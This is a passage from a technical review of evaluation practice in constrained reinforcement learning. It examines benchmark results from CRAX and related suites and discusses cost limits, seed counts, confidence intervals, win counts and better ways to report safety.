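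Training length probably did differ between Level 1 and the other two levels. An earlier version of the CRAX paper lists runs of 100 million steps. The current results repeat nearly all of that version's Level 2 and Level 3 figures, but at Level 1 they repeat only those for PPO-Sauté. Only CRPO, which the earlier version did not include, has new figures at every level. Part of the apparent effect of difficulty may therefore come from shorter training.

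This may explain why most constrained methods did so much worse at Level 3. If CRAX keeps the usual Humanoid reward, with its large bonus for staying upright, cutting the speed limit from 1.41 to 0.71 should reduce the best return possible within the limit by only about 13% before control costs. CRPO's return hardly changed between levels, though it broke the cost limit at all of them. PPO-Lagrangian's return fell by 65%, which seems more consistent with a failure to learn balance than with slower movement.

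FOCOPS clearly failed to learn the task, although it had by far the highest Humanoid return in Zhang and colleagues' 2020 experiment. Its low cost at Level 1 is weak evidence of safe behavior, because a robot that falls almost at once has no time to exceed the speed limit.

PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID ended with costs of 12 and 14, about half the limit. A well-tuned Lagrangian method should settle at the limit when it binds, but CRAX updates the weight on cost by comparing the average cost per step with d/T, the cost limit divided by the full length of an episode. On this task, d/T is 25/2,000, or 0.0125. If the robot falls after 1,000 steps on average, a cost of 0.0125 per step adds up to only 12.5 per episode. Robots that fall early would therefore train under a stricter limit than the one used to judge them. This explanation is consistent with the results on the Point robot's Goal task,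 where episodes are unlikely to end early and both methods had an average cost of 24.9.

PPO-Sauté's cost of 481 also has a plausible explanation, which is that its allowance shrinks according to a discounted sum of costs, with a discount factor of 0.99. A limit of 25 on that sum would let the robot go too fast on a quarter of all steps, or 500 in a full episode. With a factor of 0.95 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the sum could never exceed 20, so the limit would have no effect. Consistent with this, the costs were between 84 and 102 when Tomilin and colleagues tried 0.95 on three other tasks.

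### Point Circle

The Point robot's results on the circle task were (return / cost):

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 127.0 / 45.0 | 127.2 / 98.8 | 127.5 / 99.4 |
| Fixed penalty | 103.8 / 11.9 | 82.8 / 9.3 | 80.8 / 38.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 89.9 / 25.3 | 64.5 / 24.2 | 53.5 / 18.7 |
| PPO-PID | 90.5 / 21.8 | 68.9 / 26.5 | 39.9 / 21.6 |
| PPO-Sauté | 120.2 / 46.0 | 128.6 / 97.3 | 123.1 / 96.8 |
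| P3O | 96.7 / 29.0 | 60.1 / 28.3 | 61.3 / 27.5 |
| FOCOPS | 88.7 / 32.5 | 62.2 / 25.1 | 57.7 / 24.0 |
| CRPO | 114.5 / 24.7 | 88.4 / 24.4 | 67.4 / 25.3 |

Here PPO's return is steady across levels, but its costs don't fit the listed settings. At Level 1, where the boundaries are at ±1.125, 46% of the target circle lies out of bounds, as calculated earlier. At Levels 2 and 3 all of it does, because even the corners of the square are closer to the centre than the circle's radius of 1.5. In 1,000-step episodes with a cost of 1 per step outside, PPO should have costs of roughly 460 at Level 1 and 1,000 at the others. The reported costs are almost exactly a tenth of these. Either the episodes last about 100 steps, or each step outside adds only 0.1.

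In both cases, a limit of 25 lets the robot spend about a quarter of its time out of bounds, ten times as much as the settings imply. At Level 1, it could stay on the target circle past one boundary and run along the other. This path is out of bounds for 23% of a lap and earns 94% of the full reward at constant speed. CRPO came close to this, earning 90% of PPO's return while meeting the limit. PPO-Lagrangian earned 71% and slightly exceeded the limit.

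The fixed penalty beat PPO-Lagrangian at Level 1 on both return and cost, but the weight may still need adjusting. The same weight of 1 gave a cost of 1.0 on Humanoid Velocity and 151 on Point Push. Ray and colleagues objected to this unpredictability.

### Tasks where PPO already obeys

On Humanoid Height at Level 1, plain PPO had a cost of 20.2 and a return of 5,230. On Walker Pathway at Level 1, its cost was 15.0 and its return was 8,262. Both costs are below the limit of 25, so these tasks do not test how well a method handles a constraint. The same is true of Pathway at Level 2, where PPO's cost was 21.8. PPO first exceeds the limit at Level 2 of Height and Level 3 of Pathway.

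When PPO already meets the cost limit, a constrained method should match its return, but several did far worse. On Height, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 2,793, little more than half of PPO's, with a cost of 6.4. On Pathway, CRPO returned 1,147 and FOCOPS 877. Marking these agents as safe in a table credits them with meeting a limit that PPO also met without a constraint.

The per-step rule may have caused some of this loss. PPO's cost of 20.2 on Height is within the limit of 25 per episode, but it would exceed the limit of 0.025 per step if episodes averaged fewer than 808 of the possible 1,000 steps. PPO-Lagrangian would then reduce cost even though the episode total was already within the limit.

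A cost limit can also restrict one algorithm but not another on the same task. Tomilin and colleagues trained soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience instead of learning only from its latest attempts, on four of the Level 1 tasks. On Height, unconstrained SAC exceeded the limit that PPO had met. The Lagrangian version of SAC stayed within the limit and scored 4,988, against 2,719 for PPO-Lagrangian in that comparison.

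### How many seeds are enough

Fast simulation let Tomilin and colleagues measure how much the number of seeds matters. They ran 20 seeds on all eight tasks and computed 95% confidence intervals from fewer seeds. With two seeds, the interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side, compared with 40% for three seeds and 22% for five.

Part of the narrowing comes from the formula for the interval. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives it as the mean ± t·s/√n, where s is the standard deviation over n seeds. The multiplier t makes up for the fact that a few runs give a poor estimate of the spread:

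| Seeds | t | Distance from mean to end of interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 8.98 s |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 s |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 s |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 s |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47 s |

If the standard deviation s stays the same, the interval shrinks by a factor of 3.6 from two seeds to three, and halves from three to five. An interval of 22% with five seeds implies a standard deviation of about 18% of the mean. With that standard deviation, the formula gives an interval of roughly 13% for ten seeds and 8% for twenty.

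If two methods have similar means and each varies by 18% across seeds, a difference of less than about 17% between their ten-seed averages could easily be chance. CRPO's 10% lead over the fixed penalty at Level 1 of the circle task may therefore not be real. Its 27% lead over PPO-Lagrangian probably is real, although the spread differs between tasks.

On two of the eight tasks, the interval from the first three seeds was narrower than the interval from all twenty. The more likely explanation is that most runs on those tasks gave similar scores and a few gave very different ones. The alternative is that scores were normally distributed and the first three runs were close together by luck, but that would happen on only about one task in 30, and on two or more of eight tasks about 3% of the time.

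Suppose that 18 of 20 runs score close to 100, with a standard deviation of 2, and the other two fail and score 0. The average is 90, and the 20-seed interval runs from about 76 to 104. Three runs chosen at random miss both failures 72% of the time. When they do, they typically give a narrow interval of about 95 to 105, which does not contain 90. A narrow interval from three runs can therefore mean either that the method is reliable or that those runs happened to miss its failures.

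The formula assumes roughly normal scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that scores in this field are often skewed or have extreme values, and recommends an additional correction when researchers compare many algorithms and tasks. Without one, a benchmark with eight methods and eight tasks will produce some apparent differences by chance.

### One setting that reverses a ranking

Running more seeds does not correct for poorly chosen settings. CRAX takes its default settings from Brax, an earlier simulator, where they suited robots that run without constraints. Tomilin and colleagues tested alternatives on three Level 1 tasks, changing one setting at a time, with three seeds and runs of 300 million steps.

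The clip setting ε had the largest effect. PPO compares the new probability of each action with the old one, and an update gains nothing from raising the probability of a good action by more than ε. A smaller value therefore makes training more cautious. The entropy coefficient, which rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied, also mattered. On Point Push, the returns were:

| Method | Default settings | ε lowered from 0.3 to 0.1 | Entropy coefficient raised from 0.005 to 0.02 |
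|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 81.2 | 70.1 |
| PPO-PID | 31.4 | 81.4 | 69.7 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 | 74.5 |
| FOCOPS | 50.3 | Does not use ε | 29.3 |

With the defaults, FOCOPS looks far better than the other three. After the change to ε, all three earn over 80, more than FOCOPS reached with any setting in the sweeps. The main experiment uses the defaults, and there FOCOPS earns 64.3 on Point Push while PPO-Lagrangian earns 26.6. Ten seeds give a precise estimate of that difference, but it reflects the default settings as much as the algorithms.

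Changing the entropy coefficient for every method would not have been fair either, because the change nearly tripled PPO-Lagrangian's return but cut FOCOPS's by 42%. Gronauer's experiments also showed that a setting can help one method and hurt another.

Costs changed much less. Every cost in the Point Push table is between 24.2 and 25.9, so a plot of cost alone would not have shown the threefold difference in return. The main exception in the sweeps was PPO-Sauté, which either exceeded the limit or met it but lost most of its return, depending on its discount factor.

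The sweeps also show why results from a few seeds need caution. In a second set of runs lasting 500 million steps, Tomilin and colleagues varied the settings specific to safety. One was PPO-PID's integral gain, which controls how strongly past violations affect the weight. On Point Push, PPO-PID had a return of 20.8 with the default gain, 38.2 with a tenth of it, and 36.3 with ten times as much. With only three seeds, chance is a simpler explanation than a problem with the middle value alone. The evidence for lowering ε is stronger because all three methods that use it improved by a large margin, and a value of 0.2 gave results in between.

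On Reacher Reach, the results for PPO-Sauté are contradictory even at the default settings. Its return is 176.6 and its cost 6.2 in the main results, but the second sweep gives 24.8 and 12.1 for the same settings. The return of 176.6 also appears in the earlier version of the paper, where PPO's cost was 41.5. In the current version, PPO's cost is 84.8 with almost the same return, so the task has probably become harder. PPO-Sauté's score in the main results seems to come from the easier version, so it should not count in its favour against the other methods.

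### Violations during training

A method can end training within the limit after breaking it many times. Tomilin and colleagues therefore also measured cumulative violation, and found that methods that were safe at the end had exceeded the limit earlier. This is unsurprising for PPO-Lagrangian, because its penalty weight starts at zero in CRAX.

If a run records costs C_1 to C_K at regular intervals, the simplest measure of this kind is

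V = Σ max(0, C_k − d),

summed over all K records. CRAX records costs every million steps, which gives 500 records in a full run. A run with a cost of 225 for the first 20 records and 25 afterwards has V = 20 × 200 = 4,000. A run that stays at 33 throughout has V = 500 × 8 = 4,000 as well. The first was far more dangerous at the start but met the limit for the remaining 96% of training, while the second never met it. Researchers need the final cost as well as V to tell them apart.

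Unlike the cost rate of Ray and colleagues, this sum ignores costs below the limit, and a long safe period at the end does not offset an unsafe beginning.

The current version of the CRAX paper takes its scores from training episodes, during which the policy keeps changing and the agent adds noise to its actions. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, explain why costs recorded during fast parallel training can mislead. With thousands of robots running at once, the algorithm collects enough data for an update long before any episode has finished. The cost of a completed episode therefore comes partly from actions chosen by several earlier policies. Those actions also determined where the robot was when the current policy took over.

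According to its listed settings, CRAX collects about 262,000 steps per round of updates, or 128 from each of 2,048 robots. A 2,000-step velocity episode therefore spans about 16 rounds, and its recorded cost combines the behavior of successive versions of the policy. This should make little difference near the end of training, when the policy changes slowly. Early on, the recorded cost lags behind the policy, so it will be too low for a runner that has just learned to sprint and too high for one that has just learned to slow down.

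Lim and Yoo propose starting groups of robots at different points in the episode. With ten groups and 1,000-step episodes, each group covers a different stretch of 100 steps, and the sum of the ten average costs is an estimate for a whole episode. The actions in that estimate all come from the current policy, but the starting positions reflect earlier policies, so Lim and Yoo train another network to estimate the resulting error and tighten the cost limit to allow for it. On their own MJX version of Safety Gym's tasks, the method performed about as well as slower, conventional training.

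### Ant Velocity in two simulators

Tomilin and colleagues compared Ant Velocity in CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium to check that the new simulator reproduces the old tasks. They chose this task because it needs only a standard robot and a speed limit. They turned off CRAX's reward scaling and shortened its episodes from 2,000 steps to 1,000. The two versions ended with similar returns and costs, but CRAX reached them sooner.

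During training, agents in CRAX exceeded the cost limit by less than those in Safety-Gymnasium, so violations measured in one version can't be substituted for those in the other. Returns also started at about −10 in CRAX and −175 in Safety-Gymnasium, but this gap disappeared as training went on. OmniSafe, which trained the Safety-Gymnasium agents, lets the agent request motor commands beyond the permitted range and bases the control penalty on the full request, although the simulator then reduces the command to fit. CRAX keeps commands within the range from the start.

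Tomilin and colleagues present the comparison as a sanity check. It covers one robot, one algorithm and the easiest level, and they do not claim that the two versions need the same number of steps. It also provides little evidence about the navigation tasks, which differ by design.

CRAX cannot simulate some scenes because MJX does not support every kind of collision in the original MuJoCo. All tasks involve a single robot. They limit only the expected total cost, so they do not test stricter rules such as a limit on every episode. Tomilin and colleagues tried training agents from camera images instead of exact measurements of the robot and its surroundings, and regard that problem as largely unsolved.

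## Comparing agents that differ in both reward and cost

All the experiments described so far limit an average cost. They differ in how much unsafe behaviour the limit permits, how many runs each score rests on, and when the researchers measured it:

| Experiment | Cost | Cost limit | Share of steps permitted | Seeds | Final scores given as | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym, 2019 | 1 per unsafe step | 25 | 2.5% | 3 | Averages | End of training, plus cost rate during training |
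| Velocity tasks, 2020 | Speed at each step | Half of PPO's cost | No fixed share | 10 | Averages with 95% intervals | End of training, plus a retest of selected runs |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym, 2022 (Circle and Run) | 1 per unsafe step | 25 | 2.5% to 10% | 4 per setting | Averages | Final policy, without training noise |
| Safety-Gymnasium, 2023 | 1 per unsafe step | 25 | 2.5% on velocity tasks | Stated as "over 3" | Averages; OmniSafe adds standard deviations | Tests after training |
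| DSRL, 2023 | As in the original tasks | 10, 20 and 40, or 20, 40 and 80 | 3% to 13% on CarCircle | 3 per limit | Averages, often with standard deviations | Final policy, 20 episodes per run |
| CRAX, 2026 | 1 per speeding step; other scales on some tasks | 25 | 1.25% on Velocity | 10 | Averages in tables, 95% intervals in plots | End of training |

The same limit of 25 is much stricter for a CRAX runner, which may break the rule on only one step in 80, than for the ball in Bullet-Safety-Gym, which may break it on one step in ten. It is also less clear than the table suggests when the scores were measured, because Tomilin and colleagues describe CRAX's final scores in one place as averages over 128 evaluation episodes and in another as sums from training episodes.

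Counting violations during training can change which method looks best. P3O has the most wins in CRAX's summary, but when Tomilin and colleagues compared how far four methods exceeded the limit while training at Level 1, P3O was the worst on most tasks. On Humanoid Velocity, its average excess was larger than the limit.

No algorithm came first on every task in any of the large comparisons since 2022. PPO-Lagrangian was among the most reliable methods at meeting the cost limit in Safety Gym, on Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks and in CRAX. In CRAX it met the limit in 23 of 24 cases and exceeded it by 0.3 in the other. Gronauer found no such advantage for Lagrangian methods, perhaps because he tuned every algorithm separately for each task.

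Other results conflict. CPO exceeded the limit in Safety Gym but met it on most of Gronauer's tasks. FOCOPS had by far the highest Humanoid return in 2020 and one of the lowest in CRAX. The experiments used different code, settings and training lengths, so these conflicts are weak evidence about the algorithms.

### When a tenth of a point decides the ranking

If one agent earns more than another but also costs more, neither is clearly better. Most of these comparisons settle the matter as Safety Gym did in 2019, by placing every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it. Tomilin and colleagues award a win to the method with the highest return among those with a cost below 25. At Level 1 of CRAX's Point Goal task, the results were:

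| Method | Return | Cost | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 37.2 | 25.1 | No |
| PPO | 36.6 | 100.4 | No |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3 | 24.9 | Yes (wins) |
| PPO-PID | 34.0 | 24.9 | Yes |
| PPO-Sauté | 33.9 | 94.0 | No |
| P3O | 33.6 | 25.2 | No |
| CRPO | 33.2 | 24.8 | Yes |
| Fixed penalty | 27.1 | 10.2 | Yes |

FOCOPS earned a higher return than unconstrained PPO at a quarter of the cost, yet it ranks below a fixed-penalty agent that earned ten points less. FOCOPS's return is 2.9 higher than PPO-Lagrangian's and its cost is 0.2 higher, but the extra cost does not explain the extra return. PPO's cost is 75.5 higher than PPO-Lagrangian's, and its return is only 2.3 higher. At that rate, an extra 0.2 of cost would add less than 0.01 to the return.

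The difference in cost is also too small to be reliable. With ten seeds, the 95% confidence intervals on this task extend about 5% of the mean to either side, averaged over methods and over return and cost. For a cost of 25, that would be about 1.25, while FOCOPS missed the limit by 0.1.

Costs this close to the limit are common because most constrained methods are designed to bring cost to the limit. Of the 60 costs for PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO on Goal, Reach, Push and Circle, 33 are within 1 of the limit, with 20 below it and 13 at or above it.

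Moving the limit slightly shows how much the win count depends on such cases. The table below applies three limits to the same published scores. Nobody retrained the agents, which all aimed at 25:

| Method | Wins with a limit of 24.5 | Wins with a limit of 25 | Wins with a limit of 25.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| CRPO | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 2 | 1 |
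| PPO | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fixed penalty | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO-PID | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | 1 | 1 | 1 |

P3O has the most wins at every limit in the table, but the order below it depends on the exact limit. CRPO has half as many wins as FOCOPS with a limit of 24.5 or 25, and the same number with a limit of 25.5.

A win also counts the same whether the margin is large or small. P3O won Level 3 of Spider Lift with a return of 0.1 because the other methods within the cost limit earned 0.0, while PPO earned 15.6 but exceeded the limit. PPO-Lagrangian beat PPO-PID on Point Goal by 0.3, while FOCOPS won Level 1 of Point Push by 37.7. PPO won twice, both times on tasks where the limit was not binding.

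### How often chance decides who passes

Suppose an algorithm's true average cost is 23, the standard deviation across runs is 5, and the limit is 25. The average of three runs has a standard error of 5/√3 = 2.9, so the limit is 0.7 standard errors above the true cost, and the average will exceed the limit 24% of the time. With ten runs, the standard error falls to 1.6 and the probability of exceeding the limit falls to 10%.

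An unsafe algorithm with a true cost of 27 would pass just as often as this safe one fails. Running more seeds makes both errors less likely, but only if the true cost is some distance from the limit. An algorithm with a true cost of exactly 25, where a well-tuned Lagrangian method should settle, has an even chance of passing regardless of the number of seeds.

A stricter rule would require evidence that the true average is within the limit. With a measured standard deviation of 5, a one-sided 95% test requires an average cost below 16.6 with three seeds, 22.1 with ten, or 23.1 with twenty. An algorithm that settles at the limit of 25 would pass only 5% of the time. Researchers who want to meet this rule therefore need to train with a lower limit than the one they test against, which reduces return somewhat.

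### What a mean and standard deviation leave out

The chance that a band of one standard deviation contains the true average depends on the number of seeds, though readers often assume that it probably does. If run averages are normally distributed, the band contains the true average in 77% of three-seed experiments and 99% of ten-seed experiments. Two plots with identical bands can support very different conclusions, because the 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean with three seeds but only 0.7 with ten.

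With few seeds, the standard deviation is also uncertain. In 95% of three-seed experiments, the measured value lies between a sixth of the true value and almost twice the true value. With ten seeds, the range is about 0.55 to 1.45 times the true value.

A symmetric band is an especially poor summary of costs, because costs cannot fall below zero and a few runs often have very high costs. O3SRL's normalised cost of 0.68 ± 1.18 on DroneRun gives a band that starts at −0.50, although the three runs probably had costs close to 0, 0 and 2.

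Three runs can also miss the failures altogether. If one trained policy in five is unsafe, the probability that three runs include none of these is 0.8³, or 51%. The table below gives the same calculation for more seeds. Its last column shows how high the true failure rate could be, at 95% confidence, when every run was safe:

| Seeds | True cost of 23 appears to break the limit of 25 | No failure appears although one policy in five is unsafe | Highest failure rate consistent with no failures |
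|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24% | 51% | 63% |
| 5 | 19% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% | 26% |
| 20 | 4% | 1% | 14% |

Three safe runs are thus compatible with an algorithm that fails more often than it succeeds.

### Variation between runs and between episodes

Testing each policy for more episodes does not solve this problem. Let σ_run be the standard deviation of the policies' true average costs and σ_ep that of single episodes under one policy. With n runs and m test episodes per run, the standard error of the overall average is

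√(σ_run²/n + σ_ep²/(nm)).

More episodes per run shrink only the second term. If σ_run = 5 and σ_ep = 30, three runs of 1,000 episodes each give a standard error of 2.9, while ten runs of 20 episodes each give 2.6. Treating the 3,000 episodes from the three runs as independent would give a standard error of 0.56, about a fifth of the correct value.

The kind of variation that matters depends on the claim. Someone who plans to run one particular policy on a robot can test that policy for thousands of episodes, and how often the same algorithm fails in other training runs matters little. A claim that an algorithm is safe is about policies that nobody has trained yet, so testing it requires many training runs.

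Confidence intervals can reflect variation across test tasks or across training runs, and the two are easy to mix up. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by stating that its intervals reflect which test tasks were drawn, and by reporting results for each of three seeds. On the DarkRoom task, the method A-Lag had a lower cost than Safe AD, with an interval for the difference that excludes zero, but only two of the three seeds favoured A-Lag. The interval is weak evidence of whether a fourth training run would favour it too.

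### Agents that are safe because they do little

A low cost can also mean that the agent hardly does anything, as with the Doggo agents that met Safety Gym's limit and earned almost no reward. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL*, a driving study that Tetteh and Fleming published in September 2026, shows how hard this can be to detect. They compared PPO-Lagrangian with a version that earns a bonus when the scene resembles descriptions of good driving, as measured by CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The cars drove in the MetaDrive simulator with a cost limit of 25, and Tetteh and Fleming call an episode catastrophic if its cost exceeds 100.

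In the hardest setting, the bonus reduced the share of catastrophic episodes from 31.6% to 19.4%. But 28.6% of the episodes with the bonus had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% under PPO-Lagrangian, so some of these cars probably barely moved. If we exclude such episodes, 27% of the rest were catastrophic with the bonus and 33% without it, so the gap shrinks from 12 percentage points to six. This rough correction may go too far, because it removes only safe episodes, some of which may have involved careful driving.

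Across the study's 36 MetaDrive runs, return and cost had a correlation of −0.995, so runs with higher costs had lower returns. Tetteh and Fleming take this as a sign that lower cost may reflect reduced movement. The correlation alone is not enough to establish that, because a careful driver and a parked car both avoid crashes. It does suggest that crashes also reduce the return, which averaged −653 for PPO-Lagrangian and −468 with the bonus. A parked car with a return near zero would beat both averages and have no cost, so a high return on this task does not rule out idling.

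Their second driving task, FormulaOne from Safety-Gymnasium, has a track with seven stages, and the agents completed none of them in any of the 1,000 test episodes. Across six methods, average cost had a correlation of 0.98 with distance travelled, so methods that drove less far tended to have lower costs. Most of that correlation comes from PPO and one version of PPO-Lagrangian, which drove furthest and had the highest costs. The other four covered similar distances, but their costs differed by a factor of 2.5.

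Simple task measures, such as the number of goals reached, show when an agent is idling and are easier to interpret than a return. In one episode of CRAX's Point Goal task, a CRPO agent reached 31 goals while avoiding most hazards, and a PPO agent reached 33 while driving straight through the hazards. Researchers could also report the score of a policy that does nothing, as a second reference alongside PPO. On Humanoid Velocity in Safety-Gymnasium, standing still scores 5,000 with no cost, which many readers would not guess from the results tables.

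### Showing every run

The simplest remedy is to plot each run as a point, with return on one axis and cost on the other. A reader can see a single unsafe run, an idle run or two separate clusters, which a mean and standard deviation would hide. The plot is still readable with ten or twenty runs per method. A table of individual runs also works, and lets other researchers calculate statistics that the paper left out.

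The share of seeds within the limit is a more compact measure, and it is more relevant to a safety claim than the average because it shows how often training produced an acceptable policy. But it keeps the sharp boundary at 25, so an algorithm that settles exactly at the limit will fail by trivial amounts in about half its runs. Also reporting the share of seeds above a clearly dangerous cost, such as twice the limit, would separate near misses from real failures.

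With three seeds, the share of runs that exceed the limit is also very coarse. On FormulaOne, one of three runs exceeded it when Tetteh and Fleming scaled the bonus by CLIP's confidence, and two of three did without the scaling. This is weak evidence that scaling helps, because a test on the costs gave p = 0.30. If scaling had no effect, a cost difference at least this large would arise by chance in almost a third of such experiments.

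### Intervals on the difference

A confidence interval for the difference between two methods tests directly whether they differ and shows how large the difference might be. Readers often check instead whether the methods' separate intervals overlap, which is too strict a test. Suppose two methods have ten runs each, average costs of 20 and 25, and standard deviations of 5. Their 95% intervals run from 16.4 to 23.6 and from 21.4 to 28.6, so they overlap, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.3 to 9.7 and excludes zero.

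Tetteh and Fleming report such intervals for three MetaDrive settings, which they ran with three, five and ten seeds. They used the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the measured runs, with repetition, and recalculates the difference each time. Because they also print every run, it is possible to calculate conventional t intervals for comparison, as in the last column:

| Setting | Seeds per method | Change in catastrophic episodes (percentage points) | Published bootstrap interval | t interval |
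|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | +18.7 | 5.3 to 35.3 | −16 to 53 |
| Medium | 5 | +2.0 | −8.8 to 14.0 | −13 to 17 |
| Hard | 10 | −12.2 | −21.8 to −3.2 | −23 to −2 |

The bootstrap and t intervals nearly agree with ten seeds. With three seeds, the bootstrap interval is less than half as wide as the t interval and suggests a harmful effect that is not confirmed by the t interval. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that three seeds per method are too few for an exact test to reach conventional significance.

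The bonus appears to help more in harder settings, which have denser traffic and larger maps, but those settings were also run with more seeds. The apparent harm in the Easy setting could therefore be a real effect of light traffic, or it could be partly due to chance, since that setting had only three runs.

The result also changed when Tetteh and Fleming trained a second group of cars with the same configuration and five seeds per setting. In the Hard setting, 27.6% of the second group's episodes were catastrophic, compared with 19.4% in the main experiment. If they had published the second group instead, the reduction relative to PPO-Lagrangian would have been four percentage points rather than twelve.

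Even a good interval is of little use if the baseline is poorly chosen. On FormulaOne, the method with the bonus had a catastrophe rate of 8.0%, which looks worse than PPO-Lagrangian with closely matched settings (2.5%, two seeds) but better than PPO-Lagrangian with different settings (18.3%, three seeds).

### Averages that ignore extreme runs

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, proposed several now widely used statistics for experiments with few seeds. One is the interquartile mean, which *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) describes as the average of the middle 50% of runs. It excludes the highest and lowest quarters, so one exceptional run cannot dominate the result.

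The interquartile mean is useful for judging typical return, but it can make an algorithm look safe even when a quarter of its runs exceed the cost limit. Suppose the limit is 25, six of eight policies have a cost of 20, and the other two have a cost of 120. The mean cost is 45, well above the limit. The interquartile mean drops the two highest and two lowest costs, which leaves an average of 20. It would still be 20 if the two unsafe policies had costs of 1,000.

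Agarwal and colleagues also recommend stratified bootstrap intervals for averages over several tasks. The procedure resamples runs within each task, so every task keeps the same weight, and repeats this many times to see how much the average varies. Three runs on each of 20 tasks give 60 scores, which makes the interval for the overall average more reliable than one for a single task. Agarwal and colleagues still found that the intervals were too narrow with three runs per task.

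The bootstrap has a more basic limitation for safety because it can only reuse measured results. If none of the three runs on a task failed, no resampled set will contain a failure, even if a fifth of all policies would be unsafe. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends the bootstrap as the default for most comparisons, but advises researchers to look at the distribution first, since a t interval can be tighter when its assumptions hold. Neither interval can account for failures missing from the sample.

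### Measures that keep the unsafe cases

A safety claim needs measures that include bad outcomes, which an interquartile mean can leave out. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains each method with ten seeds and tests each resulting policy for 1,000 episodes. Along with interquartile means, it reports the share of episodes without any violation, the largest violation and the safety rate of the worst seed.

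The largest violation tends to grow with the number of test episodes. If one episode in 1,000 goes badly wrong, a study with three seeds and 20 episodes per seed has only a 6% chance of including such an episode, while a study with 10,000 episodes almost certainly includes one. The more thorough study then reports the worse figure, so the comparison is fair only if every method had the same number of test episodes.

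The mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes is less sensitive to a single event, but it still needs enough data, since the worst 10% of 20 test episodes is only two episodes. Calculating it separately for each seed is also better, because pooling the seeds hides whether one policy is often dangerous or all of them occasionally are.

Another option is the performance profile, a curve that *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* uses to show how scores are distributed. For costs, the curve would show the share of runs or episodes that exceed each possible cost. Readers could see how often an agent exceeds a limit of 10 or 50 instead of 25, and the extreme cases would remain visible at the end of the curve.

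### Curves over several cost limits

Training a method with several cost limits shows how much return it loses for each reduction in cost. Whether its cost is 24.9 or 25.1 then matters less, because the comparison is between whole curves. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. It adapted to all three, but lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced its return much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. A comparison at a single limit would not show this, and could favour a method that does well at 25 but poorly at 15.

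The main drawback is that three limits usually require three times as many training runs. Some offline methods avoid this by accepting the limit as an input. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one policy per dataset for these methods and a separate model for each limit for the rest. But one policy's results at three limits all depend on the same training run, so they should not count as three independent tests. Averaging the results at different limits into one score would also repeat a problem with DSRL's scoring, where a low cost under a loose limit can hide a breach of a strict one.

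### Comparing agents with a known optimum

All these measures rank methods against one another, so even the best method may be poor. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using planning tasks from industry, such as scheduling power generators and managing inventories. For the deterministic versions of these tasks, conventional optimisation software can calculate the highest return possible without violating any constraint.

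They consider an environment solved to "reasonable optimality" if an algorithm's return is within 35% of the optimum and its violation is below 25. An idle agent usually fails this test because its return is too low, and a reckless one fails because its cost is too high. At least one algorithm passed in five of the eight environments they analyse. In the other three, no algorithm passed, including the top-ranked one.

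Ramanujam and colleagues first discard any algorithm that another beats on both reward and violation, and call the rest Pareto-efficient. Applied to the Point Goal results above, this would remove PPO, P3O and PPO-Sauté, which FOCOPS beats on both measures, and leave the other five unranked. Leaving them unranked is more honest than declaring PPO-Lagrangian the winner, but the method ignores the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian was Pareto-efficient in seven environments and met the limit in only five, so it broke the limit in at least two of the environments where it counted as efficient.

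They then rank the remaining algorithms by

S = αR − (1 − α)C,

where R and C are reward and violation, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 within an environment, and α is the importance of reward. They try 101 values of α and choose the algorithm that wins over the largest part of the range. This shows how the ranking depends on a reader's priorities.

The rescaling can distort the result, though. If three algorithms have violations of 20, 60 and 100, the middle one scores 0.5. If the worst violation were 1,000 instead, the middle algorithm would score 0.04 and look almost harmless, although its behaviour had not changed. Ramanujam and colleagues warn that this can favour algorithms with high rewards.

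The exact optimum is rarely available for robots with many joints. The velocity tasks come closest to having a known optimum, since the return from running at exactly the speed limit is a useful upper estimate of it.

### What more seeds cost

One objection is that training takes a lot of computing time. In Tetteh and Fleming's study, a single run on the hardest level of FormulaOne took 19 to 23 hours, and the whole study used at least 4,222 hours of graphics-processor time. Their main FormulaOne comparison tested 11 methods on three levels with three seeds each. Raising that to ten seeds would add 231 runs. At 20 hours each, these would take about 4,600 hours, more than the entire original study. A small research group may reasonably prefer to test more ideas with fewer seeds.

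Tomilin and colleagues also point out that extra seeds narrow the intervals only slowly after the fifth. This argument works for estimating an average but not for finding rare failures. Going from five seeds to twenty cuts the chance of missing a failure that occurs in one run out of five from 33% to 1%.

Two improvements need little compute: publishing the score of every run, which requires no extra training, and testing existing policies for more episodes, which takes much less compute than training new ones. Researchers can also save runs by dropping tasks on which unconstrained PPO already meets the limit. They can start with three seeds for every method and add more only for promising ones, provided that the final scores come from the new seeds. Otherwise, choosing methods by lucky early results would bias the comparison in the same way as Gronauer's choice of settings.

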